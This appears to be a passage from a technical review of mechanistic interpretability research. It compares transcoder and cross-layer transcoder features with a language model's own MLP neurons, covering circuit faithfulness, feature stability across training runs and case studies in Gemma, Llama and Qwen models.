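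The other is to block the connection between the layers and see whether the result survives. The researcher gives the second layer an input without the relevant part of the first layer's output:

| Case | Second layer normally adds | Second layer adds when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers detect surnames from the original stream | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Toy network, both XORs true | $i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$ | $i = \text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$ |

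Removing a neuron altogether can't distinguish these cases, because it damages the result in both.

Amplification falls between the two. If each layer doubles a concept that starts with strength 1, the second layer normally adds 2, but it adds only 1 if its connection to the first layer is blocked. The blocking test therefore suggests that the second layer's amplification is a separate step, although both layers write the same concept in the same direction. Researchers would have to decide whether merging such chains counts as skipping computation.

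Lange and colleagues ran the blocking test only in the toy network, where every value has its own dimension. In a language model, a researcher would first have to identify the direction that carries the intermediate feature, and the CLT might not contain it.

### Whether the route matters if the outputs agree

One reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads researchers to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and asked the group to show such an input for the toy network. One is easy to construct for the example feature $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$. On $(2, -2, 0, 0)$, the network computes $e = 3$, $g = 0$ and $i = 2$. The feature activates at 1 and writes 1 to each of $e$, $g$ and $i$, which wrongly indicates that $c$ and $d$ differ.

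Lange agreed the test was interesting and thought it might be possible in real language models too, but he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but a circuit that describes one model would be wrong about the other. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it.

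Another objection was that a single layer can compute the toy function, so it may not matter that the CLT computes it in one. Lange replied that a one-layer account can reconstruct the network perfectly but can't be faithful to it, because the network takes two steps. Readers also suggested that the licence example may show only that the CLT happened to miss one feature. Lange answered that the sparsity loss encourages such omissions in general, and that the group was working on more cases. He added that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest for them, and that the group could not yet explain why.

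## Transcoder features and the network's own neurons (2026)

A circuit made of a network's own neurons contains no replacement parts, so it can't compute differently from the network. Researchers began training transcoders because they considered neurons too polysemantic to interpret, but recent work has weakened that argument. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that neurons come close to SAE features on standard benchmarks once researchers set weak activations to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues then argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features.

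### Circuits made of neurons

Arora's group, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, made two changes to the usual method. One was to treat the MLP's hidden activations, the values just before $W_{\text{out}}$, as its neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, but $W_{\text{out}}$ mixes thousands of neurons into each entry. The activation function acts on each hidden value separately, which encourages the network to keep individual neurons meaningful. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

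The group also changed how it scores each neuron's importance. The common method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on a contrasting prompt, and averages the slope of the output over those steps. This takes several backward passes (ten in these experiments) and can be noisy in deep models. The alternative, RelP, takes one backward pass and holds the attention patterns, the normalization and part of the activation function fixed, much like a local replacement model. Only the product in each gated neuron remains nonlinear. If a neuron multiplies readings of 2 and 3, its output is 6, but multiplying each reading by its slope and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every product so that the contributions add up to the output.

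The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. "The parents" takes "are" and "The parent" takes "is", and harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence types, the group chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. It set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, preserved nearly all of the preference, and setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features needed a similar number of units. Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

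The comparison uses SAEs rather than transcoders, and its sentences follow simple templates. The neurons are also densely connected. Starting from 1,000 important neurons, reaching 80% of the original preference took about 100,000 connections between them.

The method selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked 23 neurons with clear descriptions from this set. These 23 fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic had found in another model with a cross-layer transcoder. Rescaling a group's activations changed the answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

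A person still can't easily read 257 neurons. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up on describing neurons automatically, found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of this model. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort the features of transcoder graphs into groups, a task that can take a researcher an hour or two per graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the language model found a group for the intermediate state or country. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

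The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers rank its parts. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learned the ranking by training and did better on a public benchmark than the gradient-based methods they tested. But in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

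### One gated neuron as two features

If neurons make good circuits, transcoders need another justification. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared transcoder features with individual neurons in gated MLPs. A gated neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ are two readings of the residual stream. Large activations usually have a positive $g$, while $u$ is positive about as often as negative. For large $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the slope of the activation is approximately

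$$\nabla_x a \approx u\, w_{\text{gate}} + g\, w_{\text{up}}$$

When the two readings have similar size, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is negative.

A neuron with $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{up}} = (0, 1)$ that writes along $d$ behaves like two features. On the input $(3, 3)$, its activation is about 9 and grows fastest along $(1, 1)$, so it acts like a feature that reads $(1, 1)$ and writes $d$. On $(3, -3)$, its activation is about −9 and grows in magnitude fastest along $(1, -1)$, so it acts like a feature that reads $(1, -1)$ and writes $-d$. Splitting each neuron this way turns the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B into 20,480 half-neurons.

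### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features formed a separate cluster, although its boundary varied between 0.6 and 0.9.

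The table gives neuron features' share of all features and of all activations. The first two columns of figures cover one layer about two thirds of the way through the network, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column averages over the second half of the network, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Features, one layer | Activations, one layer | Activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
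| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The claim that they account for over half of late-layer activations depends on the threshold and the layers. By the stricter measure in the last column, it holds for seven of the 13 transcoders.

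For eight of nine transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. In the first third, they made up at most 33%. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them worse targets for a transcoder to copy.

### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

Each active feature contributes a matrix to a transcoder's Jacobian, the outer product of the direction it writes and the direction it reads. Researchers can therefore add up the matrices for any subset of features and compare the sum with the MLP's Jacobian. In Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, an equal number of the MLP's most active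 neurons had a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did.

This test favours neurons to some extent, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Olah's argument about superposition applies here too, since part of that Jacobian may reflect side effects of how the layer stores its features. But if the other features captured important parts of the computation, they would probably add more than they do.

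### Recurrence across training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same features if those features are really in the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs often don't. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

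Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, with 64 active features per token, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similarity above 0.7 in both the reading and writing directions.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
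| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the largest transcoder, 91% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 1% of other features. Making the transcoder 30 times wider only raised the number of recurring features from 9,800 to 22,000, which is about the number of half-neurons in the layer.

In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features did not match a neuron. The researchers have no explanation for these features. The finding that mainly neuron features are stable therefore applies to their TopK transcoders, not to transcoders in general.

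Training time and sparsity also affect feature stability, at least for SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability generally rises with more training text. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable in SAEs with 64 active features per token, but almost none were in SAEs with 256.

An unstable feature, one that doesn't recur across training runs, can still reflect something real. Suppose a layer uses a two-dimensional plane, which one run covers with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The best matches have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature recurs, but both sets of features span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports this kind of pattern in SAEs. It also reports that unstable features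 individually have little effect on reconstruction and prediction, which agrees with the transcoder results.

### Distance from the starting weights

Training barely changed many of the features that don't match neurons. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder directions of these features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, compared with close to zero for features that match neurons. In the one JumpReLU transcoder whose starting weights the researchers had saved, most of the features that still fired had moved substantially, whether or not they matched a neuron, so this evidence, too, is strongest for TopK.

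Some neurons may lack a matching feature only because no feature started near them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tried neuron initialization, which starts each feature's reading direction at that of a random half-neuron plus 10% noise. With 256,000 features, the share whose reading direction had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also converged faster and left fewer features that never fire. But much of this alignment may be left over from initialization, and the features' writing directions varied more. In one such transcoder, 69% of features still did not meet the definition of a neuron feature.

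### Neurons as a replacement model

Transcoders might still be worth using if they imitate the network better than thresholded neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues found that thresholded neurons were worse than transcoders on both FVU and KL divergence, and Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons. They then added one learned linear map to each layer's output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their FVU remained much higher. Adding parameters to the correction reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence.

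The researchers conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear maps partly on KL divergence and don't mention doing so for the transcoders. Similar extra training had lowered the KL divergence of Lindsey and colleagues' skip transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from training on KL divergence. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders at the usual numbers of active features.

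### Arithmetic and line breaks

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream and found 87 in a public transcoder with 131,000 features. The writing directions of 63 of these features closely matched those of neurons.

| Removed from the model | Accuracy on addition |
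|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features close to neurons | 75.2% |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 closely matched features lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so they seem to matter once those 63 are gone.

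Their other case concerns line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular positions in a line and help the model predict where the line will end. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to fixed line widths. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest position features followed the response of a single neuron. A looser search over all layers found 142 candidates, of which only 27 were neuron features.

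### What transcoders find that neurons lack

Transcoder features can represent common word pairs much better than a model's own neurons. For each of 1,500 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", the researchers chose the feature or neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated that feature or neuron most strongly contained the pair. This was true for 75.6% of pairs with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for almost none with the model's neurons. Two transcoders for Qwen3 4B scored 21.7% and 2.6%, so the result depends heavily on training. On 113 broader classification tasks, single neurons matched or outperformed transcoder features in all eight models.

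Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three such neurons in layer 22 respond. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features that fired only on "red". The output direction of one of these features had a similarity of 0.73 to the "red" and "transparent" neuron alone, but 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons. This result comes from a single prompt, and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had no such features in its graph.

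Neurons are also harder to interpret at weak activations. When a language model judged only the examples with the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features. With examples from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores.

### Limits and advice

The Jacobian test covers only small changes to the input, so it can't show how a transcoder responds when a researcher removes a feature. The models are mostly dense base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and all interpretability scores come from automatic methods.

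Shabalin and Piotrowski also took a preliminary look at two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But cross-layer transcoders are meant to find features that neurons in several layers compute jointly, and such a feature might not resemble any single neuron even if the connections are faithful.

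They advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. This rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 131,584 neurons. A transcoder trained on such a layer had features matching only 25.6% of the layer's neurons. Even an MLP trained to imitate a Gemma layer, with the same design and width, reproduced only 72.6% of that layer's neurons.

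For comparisons with neurons, they recommend keeping about the 64 most active neurons per token and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. In a wide transcoder, they suggest focusing mainly on the features that recur across training runs and agree with the layer's own computation.
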